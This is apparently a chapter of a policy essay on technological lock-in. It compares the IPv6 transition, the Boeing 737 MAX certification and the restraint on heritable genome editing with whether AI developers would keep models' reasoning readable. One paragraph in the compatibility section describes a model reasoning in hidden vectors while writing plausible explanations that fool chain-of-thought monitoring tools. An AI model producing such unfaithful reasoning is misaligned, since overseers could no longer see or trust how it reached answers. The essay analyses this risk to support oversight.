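The Internet Protocol defines how computers address and forward packets, the small units into which they divide data. Version 4, or IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by 1990 engineers could see that these would run out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards, published a full specification of version 6, or IPv6, in December 1998. IPv6's designers lengthened addresses from 32 bits to 128, which provides enough for every device, and deliberately changed little else.

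In *IPv6*, the network researcher Geoff Huston (2026) recalls that the Internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, switched to IPv4 on 1 January 1983, when operators shut down every machine and restarted it with the new protocol. Huston considers such a "flag day" impossible now, because the Internet has become a collection of separate markets and nobody can order a change.

IPv4 and IPv6 are also incompatible. A computer that uses only IPv6 cannot exchange packets directly with one that uses only IPv4, because the longer address does not fit into the space that IPv4 provides. Early adopters therefore have to run both until everybody they deal with has IPv6. APNIC, which allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the share of users worldwide with working IPv6 at 42 percent in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). By that figure, a website that gave up IPv4 would become unreachable for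 more than half of its potential audience. A website that runs both stays reachable for everyone, but it still needs an IPv4 address and gains little, since IPv6 is no faster or more secure.

For years, this left everyone waiting for somebody else. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains that software developers had no reason to support IPv6 if computers did not, computer makers had no reason if Internet providers did not, and providers had no reason if no computers or software would use it. Operating system makers added support first, so computers running their systems had to send IPv6 packets across IPv4 networks by wrapping them inside IPv4 packets. The first widely used method failed in 20 to 30 percent of attempts and its successor in about 40 percent, which damaged IPv6's reputation.

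Meanwhile, network operators had found an alternative to switching in network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router, for example, gives each phone and laptop a private address and keeps track of which reply belongs to which device. An operator can install NAT without waiting for any other network, whereas the usefulness of IPv6 depends on whether other networks adopt it. By 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses. Sharing addresses abandoned the original principle that every device should have its own, but existing applications kept working, and the pressure to move to IPv6 eased.

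IPv6 adoption began to rise only after the central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and mobile companies began building 4G networks, which could carry both protocols at no extra cost. Adoption rose from 0.5 percent of users in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018. In April 2026, Google recorded half of its users on IPv6 for the first time. APNIC's figure was lower, at 42 percent, probably because it weights each country by its number of Internet users. IPv6's share of traffic can be much smaller than its share of users. The network engineer Randy Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, pointed to about 10 percent at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to each other. In 2024, APNIC extended the recent trend in a straight line, which put the end of the transition in late 2045.

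Past spending on equipment, as well as compatibility, delayed the move to IPv6. APNIC notes that established providers had spent heavily on IPv4 networks and wanted a return on that money, whereas newcomers such as Reliance Jio in India could build around IPv6 from the start. But operators have replaced most of what they owned in 1998, so old equipment can hardly explain a transition of nearly three decades by itself. They kept buying equipment that supported IPv4 because the people they needed to reach still used it.

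| Change | Cost of changing the equipment | Who could coordinate it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern US railways to a compatible gauge | Low, about $90 to $150 a mile | A cartel of the main companies | Two days in 1886, after months of preparation |
| Australian railways to a common gauge | High, and rising with delay | Governments that disagreed over costs | Partial, after more than a century |
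| ARPANET to IPv4 | Restarting every machine with new software | The operators of one small network | One day in 1983 |
| Internet from IPv4 to IPv6 | Low for software, higher for large networks | Nobody | About half of users by 2026 |

Compatibility therefore seems to lock in a design more firmly than heavy equipment does if nobody can coordinate a change. This is because each user would still lose by switching first, even after the old equipment had worn out.

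### What other people rely on in an AI model

The architecture of an AI model differs from a railway gauge or a network protocol in that one developer can change it alone. Two railways must share a gauge before a wagon can pass between them, and two computers must share a protocol before they can exchange a packet. Customers reach a model by typing text or through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. If the developer replaces a transformer with another kind of network, a customer's program can keep sending the same requests and receiving answers in the same form. Similarly, a railway can replace steam locomotives with diesel ones without its neighbours doing the same, as long as the wheels still fit the track.

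Some compatibility pressure remains. Customers tailor their instructions to a particular model and have to test them again when it changes. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also depend on other people's software, which may not support an unfamiliar architecture. Both are reasons for a developer to hesitate, but neither requires the rest of the industry to switch at the same time.

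The API is a stronger candidate for lock-in, since thousands of programs may rely on its format. But because the format hides how the model works, developers can more easily change the model's internals. Many companies accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its own models, which helps customers switch between models that work quite differently.

The need for compatibility would help keep AI reasoning readable only if people or programs outside the company that develops the model came to depend on the reasoning text itself, and few currently can. For example, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the raw chain of thought. Customers who have never received the raw text have no software that would break if it disappeared.

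Shared protocols for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, could make it harder for developers to abandon readable reasoning. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way for models to use outside tools and data. Such protocols standardise the messages that pass between systems, and a model that reasons in hidden vectors can write these messages just as well. They would favour readable reasoning only if they required each agent to send the reasoning behind its requests, and if other agents refused requests without it. A developer that abandoned readable reasoning would then have its agents' requests refused, much as a website that gave up IPv4 would lose visitors who cannot connect over IPv6.

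Stored memories could either weaken or strengthen lock-in. If an AI system keeps its notes about a user or a project as ordinary text, almost any later model can read them, whatever its architecture. If it keeps them as internal vectors, which people cannot read, only the model that produced them, or one trained to interpret them, can use them directly. A company with years of such vectors would find it expensive to change models, especially if it had not kept the original text, so it would have a reason to keep using that format.

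Tools built to read chains of thought would protect readable reasoning most directly. In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer abandoned readable reasoning because the $50 million gain exceeded the $40 million cost, which included $10 million from lost compatibility. Suppose instead that 250 customers had built their safety checks around such tools, and that losing each customer would cost the developer $100,000. Lost compatibility would then cost $25 million, raising the total cost to $55 million, and the developer would keep readable reasoning.

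A workaround like the one that kept IPv4 in use could weaken this protection. A developer could train a model to reason in vectors and then write a plausible explanation in the format that the monitoring tools expect. If that satisfied four-fifths of the 250 customers, the cost of lost compatibility would fall to $5 million and the total cost to $35 million, and the developer would leave. The tools would still run, but the text might no longer show how the model had reached its answer. Customers would need a way to check that the text was the model's actual reasoning, which a shared file format cannot provide.

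Coordination may also be easier among AI developers than among the networks that make up the Internet. Puffert counts 14 major railways in the final Southern conversion, and the number of companies training the most capable models is probably no larger. A group of that size could agree to keep its models' reasoning readable, or agree to stop doing so. Timing also mattered in one of Puffert's simulations, in which all new builders came to strongly prefer the narrow gauge after a broad-gauge network had begun to form. The narrow gauge still spread widely if 64 of the 256 lines had been built by then, but not if 72 had. The exact threshold doesn't apply to AI, but a rule that agents must exchange readable reasoning would be much easier to introduce before most agents had come to work without it.

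## Aircraft type certificates

Airliner makers must get their designs approved by a government body, whereas the Southern railways needed a cartel to coordinate their change of gauge, and nobody can order the Internet's networks to adopt IPv6. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and no airline may carry passengers in an aircraft whose design lacks one. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing still builds 737s under an amended version of the same certificate.

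### How certification holds a design

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show through calculations and tests that its design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards. For large airliners, these standards range from handling near a stall to the warnings pilots receive. The certificate applies to the design, and each aircraft built must match that design before the FAA certifies it as fit to fly.

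The manufacturer also needs approval to change the design later, even to improve it. If an aircraft is not unsafe but could be made safer, rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, allow the manufacturer to submit the change but do not require it to. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to carry out a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft complies. For smaller changes, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate.

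These rules stop a manufacturer from quietly removing a costly safety feature that the standards require. The manufacturer can still change designs, because a new one that meets the standards can get its own certificate. But certification indirectly keeps old designs in production by making a modified version easier to approve than a new aircraft.

### What a modified aircraft may keep

Much of this advantage comes from section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, known as the Changed Product Rule. An older wording in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022) generally let a manufacturer choose between the standards in its original certificate and the current ones. The FAA reversed this default in a rule in the Federal Register (2000) because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones.

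Under the present text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of application. The manufacturer may use older standards if any of the following applies:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

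A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its original certification. If a manufacturer fits larger engines to an old airliner, for example, the engine mountings must normally meet today's standards, while the passenger doors can stay as they were. Even with an exception, every part must meet at least the standard already in the certificate. An application for an airliner lasts five years, so standards that the FAA issues during that time do not apply to it.

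The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule is meant to make manufacturers evaluate a change and its effects without recertifying the whole aircraft. This saves work on parts that have flown safely for years, but it depends on someone correctly identifying everything the change affects.

### Why Boeing amended the 737

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing at first preferred to design a new small airliner, and the head of its commercial aircraft division told employees in January 2011 that one might come out towards the end of the decade. The plan changed that spring, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's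 Democratic staff. American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Instead of a new design, Boeing offered the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

Aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. These figures cover all development work, so they do not show how much of the difference came from certification. Boeing announced the re-engined 737, the MAX, in August 2011. The FAA approved it in March 2017, and it entered service that May, probably a few years before a new aircraft could have.

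Time may have mattered more to Boeing than development cost. The company had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX when the FAA approved it. A saving of $7 billion spread over those orders comes to about $1.9 million per aircraft. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, so each sale lost to Airbus would have cost Boeing several times what it saved per aircraft by keeping the old design.

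Compatibility also favoured the 737. Airlines already employed pilots who had trained on it, and one of Boeing's main aims was to let those pilots fly the new model without simulator training. Railways kept a common gauge for a similar reason, although the new 737 had to be compatible with pilots' training rather than with existing track.

Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model, including 94 in its systems and 56 in its airframe. The FAA decided in July 2012 that together they amounted to a significant change, so current standards applied by default. Boeing then asked for exceptions. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 40 regulations with exceptions. The resulting requirements mixed standards from 1967, from the year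 of Boeing's application and from the decades between.

One exception concerned the system that alerts pilots to faults. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that shows faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such display, and Boeing's staff recognised in June 2012 that its warnings would not meet the latest rule. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical, with the "cost of complying not commensurate with degree of safety improvement". They also warned that compliance would mean delays and more pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument, and the MAX kept most of the older warnings.

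### What the two crashes revealed

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

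MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In its review, the FAA (2022) identified the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of the software's control as safety issues.

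The sensors were the same as on the previous model. As the Joint Authorities Technical Review points out, they therefore fell outside the "change and areas affected by the change", even though the new software depended on them. The panel recommended that certification also cover areas *affecting* a change. It found that the process handled individual changes well but did poorly at assessing their cumulative effect and how the crew would respond. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer accommodate safety advances.

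Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the rules on whether the MAX needed a new certificate and which standards applied to it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

It is less clear whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. A separate committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, and each said that a new certificate would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amendment had let Boeing avoid modern alerting standards. Some experts also think that a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. But certification has also missed hazards in new designs. In 2013,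 the FAA grounded Boeing's recently certified 787 after two battery fires. Investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the worst effects of a battery failure and that the FAA had not noticed.

Weak oversight is another explanation that does not depend on the age of the design. The FAA authorises some of Boeing's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel found Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them and too few FAA specialists had worked on the MAX. The old design made MCAS necessary and allowed the older warnings to remain, but it did not force Boeing to rely on one sensor. A careful reviewer could have objected to that under either kind of certificate.

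### Reform after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to make major changes to its policies and procedures (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The Act includes sections on safety assessments, crew alerting and aircraft that do not conform to their approved design (U.S. Congress, 2020). Section 117 directed the FAA to revise its process for amending type certificates. The FAA also had to consider whether to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, and whether to set a date after which a certificate could no longer be amended.

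An expiry date would directly remedy this kind of lock-in by eventually forcing a manufacturer to submit its whole design to current standards. The research organisation MITRE studied the idea for the FAA and advised against it after comparing the costs and benefits. It proposed that regulators identify the standards most critical to safety and limit how far manufacturers could negotiate exceptions to them. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), an international group of regulators reached similar conclusions. Most of its members also favoured abolishing the exception for impractical requirements, which Boeing had used for the MAX's warnings.

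In August 2026, more than five years after Congress acted in response to two fatal crashes, the regulation still allowed a manufacturer to keep an older standard on grounds of cost. A month earlier, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still recommending definitions of terms such as "significant change", "substantial change" and "impractical". Foreign regulators had objected to one of the committee's earlier definitions, partly because they thought it might lead to fewer changes being found significant. The committee also wanted the public to be able to comment on exceptions for impractical requirements.

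### When a certifier can hold a design

An aviation regulator has power mainly because it decides whether anyone can use an aircraft. At Moody's estimate of profit per aircraft, Boeing's 3,600 orders for the MAX were worth roughly $43 billion to $54 billion in profit, and Boeing could have earned none of it without approval. In the earlier condition for keeping a safer design, this lost profit is part of P, the expected penalty, and the chance of incurring the loss is close to one.

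The regulator can also ground an aircraft that is already in service. On 13 March 2019 the FAA prohibited flights by the MAX in the United States. Southwest Airlines reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAXs. By January 2020 the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than twice the $7 billion it had apparently saved by not developing a new aircraft. An airline could not ignore the order, because every flight takes place in public and needs an airport.

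Few companies make large airliners, so the FAA can keep a permanent office to oversee Boeing. Having so few manufacturers also makes the FAA dependent on Boeing for expertise. Elias notes that Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The pressure on Boeing's staff shows the risk of doing so.

Inspectors can compare a wing or a door with an approved drawing, and they can test requirements in the standards, such as the rule that an urgent warning must reach pilots through at least two senses. Software is harder to judge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on when a change needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software, or in what pilots have to do, as substantial. Some tests also relied on doubtful assumptions about how quickly a pilot would recognise and respond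 to a failure.

Recognition abroad gives a certificate much of its commercial value. Authorities examine and validate one another's approvals, and they try to keep their rules similar so that manufacturers don't face a different process in every country. A company that moved its headquarters to a country with weak rules would still need approval in the main markets. This system depends on the authorities trusting one another. *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, an article on AviationPros, described the international panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-held position as the world's leading regulator.

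The case for holding designs in this way is the safety record. Over the five years before the panel wrote, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Training, maintenance and air traffic control contributed too, but letting manufacturers change approved designs at will would put some of that record at risk. But approval takes time and money for safer designs as well. If regulators made the rules for amendments stricter, they could also discourage manufacturers from making modest improvements to aircraft that will keep flying anyway.

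MITRE's proposal suggests reducing this conflict by fixing the few requirements that matter most and leaving the rest of the design open. For AI, a certifier might require readable reasoning and let developers choose any architecture that provides it. But it could not easily copy the Changed Product Rule. Boeing could replace the 737's engines without changing its sensors, whereas retraining a neural network can alter all of its parameters at once. An inspector would then have no clearly unaffected part to exempt from re-examination.

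## The restraint on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing looks much harder to control than aviation, where regulators oversee a few large manufacturers whose products are hard to hide. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. Scientists have published the method, the equipment is modest, and many laboratories could attempt it. AI research is similar in that open publication and the number of developers make it hard to keep a safer design in place. So far, though, only the Chinese researcher He Jiankui is publicly known to have produced children this way, and he went to prison.

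### Why CRISPR made editing cheap

The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, which dates from 2012, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen site. The cell then repairs the break, and scientists can supply a corrected piece of DNA for it to copy. *Human gene editing*, a review of Canadian policy, describes such tools as relatively inexpensive and broadly accessible.

In principle, a clinic could inject the editing tool into an egg along with the sperm during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites Lucas Harrington's estimate that this could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Harrington later co-founded an embryo-editing company, so he may be optimistic. Gene therapies for people already born often cost millions of dollars per patient, partly because the tool has to reach the right organs. These therapies alter only somatic cells,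 which are not involved in reproduction, so patients do not pass the changes on.

The method is cheap but unreliable. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, and a faulty repair can delete DNA or even cause the loss of a whole chromosome. CRISPR may also edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may miss errors in the rest.

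Newer tools reduce some of these risks. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies, from Cambridge and Columbia universities, that used it on donated human embryos. Both teams found that it made chromosome damage less likely, but they still found mosaicism and unintended edits. The restraint has therefore never been tested by a technique that most specialists considered ready to use.

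### He Jiankui and the calls for a moratorium

Many prohibitions are older than CRISPR. Canada passed its ban in 2004, and *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reported that 13 of 14 countries surveyed prohibited genetic changes to the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and the embryos they form. So governments did not need to agree on a new principle once editing became practical.

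Scientists also called for restraint. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington unanimously called it "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing it was safe, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). In 2017 a committee of the US national academies tentatively accepted heritable editing under strict conditions. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* found that few other professional groups would go that far and that most opposed it for the time being.

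In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus. The organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, condemned his work. But in their closing statement, quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they also called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

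Others wanted a firmer commitment. In March 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on all clinical uses of heritable genome editing, as Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing* reports. They suggested that it last five years, after which a country could go ahead if it had notified the public, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. Governments would have made these commitments voluntarily.

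He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence in 2019. China's prohibition at the time rested on guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. The authorities punished him under rules about practising medicine, on a charge of "illegal medical practices". The sentence probably discouraged imitators, but it came too late to prevent the experiment, which the public learned of only after the twins had been born.

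### How many countries prohibit it

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 106 countries. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, written by one of the survey's authors.

| Policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Countries |
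|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| No relevant policy found | 28 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |

The Center, a watchdog group critical of heritable editing, emphasises that 96 percent of the countries with a relevant policy prohibit it. That is 71 percent of all the countries surveyed. A company looking for somewhere to operate would be more interested in the 28 countries without a policy.

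The survey also provides little information about enforcement. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified the texts of policies without examining each one in its national context. A guideline could therefore count as a prohibition, just as a criminal law could.

Countries are much more permissive about editing embryos in laboratory research that does not lead to a pregnancy. Eleven explicitly allowed it, 23 prohibited it, and most had no specific policy. In practice, the main restraint applies when somebody tries to create a child from an edited embryo.

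### What has held the restraint

American law also restricts the move from the laboratory to patients. Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new medical technology on people, and Congress has forbidden the agency to accept applications that involve edited embryos. Privately funded laboratory editing remains legal, according to the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen in Jewish World Review. A start-up can therefore improve its technique for years but cannot lawfully offer it to patients. To do so anyway, it would need a fertility clinic with doctors willing to risk their careers.

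Funding and patents add obstacles. The US National Institutes of Health restricts the use of germline editing. The Broad Institute, a research centre whose scientists developed base editing and prime editing, told Undark that its written CRISPR licences prohibit changes to the human germline. Non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research. The patent holder can therefore restrict commercial use even though anyone can read how the method works.

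Journals and professional standing matter because most people with the necessary skills want careers in science or medicine. *Nature* published the Cambridge study, so scientists can earn recognition for editing embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Institutions can also punish misconduct. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that, after a death in a trial of non-heritable gene editing, Chinese authorities dismissed the two lead researchers and barred them from state science projects for five years. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial despite insufficient safety evidence, so professional review does not always stop a dangerous experiment.

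Gene-therapy companies, the best organised in the field, also support the restraint and have commercial reasons to do so. They treat somatic cells and would gain little from embryo editing, but a scandal over it could damage public trust in their own treatments.

### Weak demand from patients

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because IVF clinics can already test embryos and implant a healthy one. How well this works depends on how many faulty copies of a gene the parents carry. The last column below assumes that a couple has five embryos and that each inherits its genes independently.

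| Parents' genes | Average share of embryos affected | Chance that all five are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Disease needs two faulty copies; each parent has one | One quarter | 1 in 1,024 |
| Disease needs one faulty copy; one parent has one | One half | 1 in 32 |
| Disease needs two faulty copies; each parent has two | All | Certain |
| Disease needs one faulty copy; one parent has two | All | Certain |

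Screening cannot help the couples in the last two rows, but they are very rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, whereas IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023. The numbers are larger elsewhere. A 2020 report by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

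A company would struggle to make money from the American cases alone. If a dozen families a year each paid a hypothetical $100,000, the revenue would be $1.2 million. Harrington's company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million and would need 25 years to earn that much, even if it had no costs.

These estimates leave out couples for whom screening works badly. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a couple in California who, after three rounds of IVF, had eight embryos with normal chromosomes but only three without the variant for a degenerative nerve disease. They wanted three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Editing could in theory correct the variant in the other five. But current methods usually edit an embryo before anyone can test it, so a clinic would have to expose healthy embryos to the risks of editing as well.

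Enhancement could create a far larger market. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry argued that screening leaves so few medical cases that enhancement is the only real use for germline editing. Experts doubt that editing would work for complex traits such as intelligence. Demand may therefore stay weak only until companies have a convincing enhancement to sell.

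### New pressure in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, several American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, has backers including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the technique is safe, but Business Standard (2025) reported that the company was considering places such as the United Arab Emirates, which permits research in this area. Two others, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, had closed by April 2026, citing money problems and internal conflict. Their failure is consistent with weak demand, although young companies often fail for such reasons.

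Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the company's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct disease-causing mutations. Tie hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. She is openly trying to change the law, which suggests that the prohibition still constrains companies that want American patients.

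In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. According to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they also wanted governments to strengthen legal bans, and institutions to deny unsanctioned projects money and academic rewards and restrict their access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. The three bodies repeated their call in November 2025 after further news of commercial projects.

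The most immediate threat to this restraint may be clinics in countries with weak rules. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and professor emerita of law, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Something similar has already happened with three-person IVF, which combines DNA from three people, mainly to avoid certain inherited diseases. The United States prohibits it, but the Center for Genetics and Society reported in November 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients.

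### What carries over to AI

When a method is published and many laboratories are able to use it, somebody can break a restraint, as He Jiankui did, but others will not necessarily follow. Governments could leave embryo research largely alone because they controlled the step from laboratory to pregnancy. Regulators might likewise let AI developers study latent reasoning but forbid them to sell models that use it.

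Such a rule would miss much of the benefit to the developer. A company with a more capable AI design can use it for its own software and research as soon as training ends, without a clinic, a patient or even a customer. It can measure an improvement in days and use the results in its next model, whereas someone who edits an embryo must wait through a pregnancy and then for years of evidence about the child's health before knowing whether the procedure worked.

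The same penalty would therefore have different effects in the two fields. A 3 percent chance of a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of $3 million, more than the hypothetical $1.2 million a year from American embryo editing. That risk would hardly affect the AI developer in the earlier example, who expected to gain $50 million by abandoning readable reasoning. The actual gain from abandoning a safer AI design is uncertain, but if it is large, a regulator would need a heavier penalty or a better chance of catching offenders.

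Developers who break an AI rule could also be harder to catch. Heritable editing needs prospective parents and medical staff, any of whom might talk, and a genetic test might later find the change in the child. A model that a company uses only internally may leave no evidence outside the company. An AI rule would have to give inspectors access to the developer's systems, which a ban on selling the model would not provide.

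A restraint on AI design would also have different supporters. Gene-therapy companies can oppose embryo editing without giving up a product of their own, but leading AI companies would be restricting a design that any of them might want to use. They might still support a rule if they feared that one company's accident would bring tighter regulation for all. The public is also likely to feel less strongly about whether a model reasons in words or vectors than it does about altering future children.

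Embryo screening suggests a more practical way to preserve a safer AI design. Screening gives most couples what they want from editing, so they lose little under the prohibition. If developers improved readable reasoning until it performed almost as well as latent reasoning, they would gain less by switching, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter them.

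## The cost of moving an AI model to a different design

The claim that AI designs resist lock-in depends heavily on retraining being cheap. The $20 million cost of new training and tools in the earlier hypothetical case was only an assumption. The history of language models provides mixed evidence for the claim. Researchers abandoned the leading architecture within about two years after 2017, but they have kept its successor ever since.

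### How transformers replaced recurrent networks

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a training program could not process all the tokens of a text at once. This wasted much of the power of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The network could also lose information about an early word as later tokens changed the hidden state.

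Researchers first added attention to recurrent translation systems to help them relate distant words. *Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by a team mostly from Google, kept attention and removed recurrence. The resulting transformer could process a whole training text in parallel and connect any two words directly. The field adopted it quickly. ELMo, a prominent language model released in February 2018, was still recurrent, but OpenAI's first GPT model that June and Google's BERT that October were both transformers.

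Switching took little extra work or money at the time. Models were small, researchers trained most of them from scratch anyway, and their existing tools worked for both architectures. The gain was large, and no customer depended on which architecture a model used.

A transformer's attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to store data about every earlier token while it writes. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, avoid both problems. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta et al., 2024) reports that they can produce text about five times as fast as transformers.

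### Why the architecture has lasted

Leading language models have nevertheless remained transformers for about nine years, as far as companies' limited disclosures show. Training methods changed repeatedly over the same period. Developers began with next-word prediction, added training on human ratings, and from September 2024 used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Since then, the best score on the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

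It is hard to tell whether transformers have lasted because they are better or because they have had more investment. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the new recurrent designs beat transformers in controlled experiments at small and medium scale, but that the best transformers still did significantly better on practical tasks. Those transformers had also received far more engineering. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that we can find out whether a neglected approach is better only by putting similar time and effort into it, and that every decision to stay with the familiar approach makes it easier to stay the next time. The same problem arises in comparing light-water reactors with other reactor designs.

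The newer designs have received funding, though. Companies and research institutes have trained Mamba models from scratch on between 1.2 trillion and more than 5 trillion tokens. A design can also fail to spread even when it is very easy to try. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a change that would make artificial neurons more like biological ones and would often take a single line of code. Few researchers adopted it, because they were not trying to imitate the brain. The transformer's long use is therefore weak evidence that switching costs are high.

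### Converting a trained model

A developer can move a trained transformer to a new architecture without training a model from scratch. It can replace or rearrange some of the transformer's layers, then train the result briefly until it performs well again. Most of what the model learned stays in the parameters the developer keeps.

Wang and colleagues used this method to replace attention with Mamba layers. Attention calculates three vectors for each token: a key, which other tokens are matched against; a query, which does the matching; and a value, which holds the content to pass on. A linear recurrent layer has a similar structure:

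h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here h is the hidden state, x is the input and y is the output. A controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, B how it writes new input into the state, and C how it reads the state. The team initialized the parameters for x, B and C from those that had produced the value, key and query. Only A and a small component that controls the timing of updates were new.

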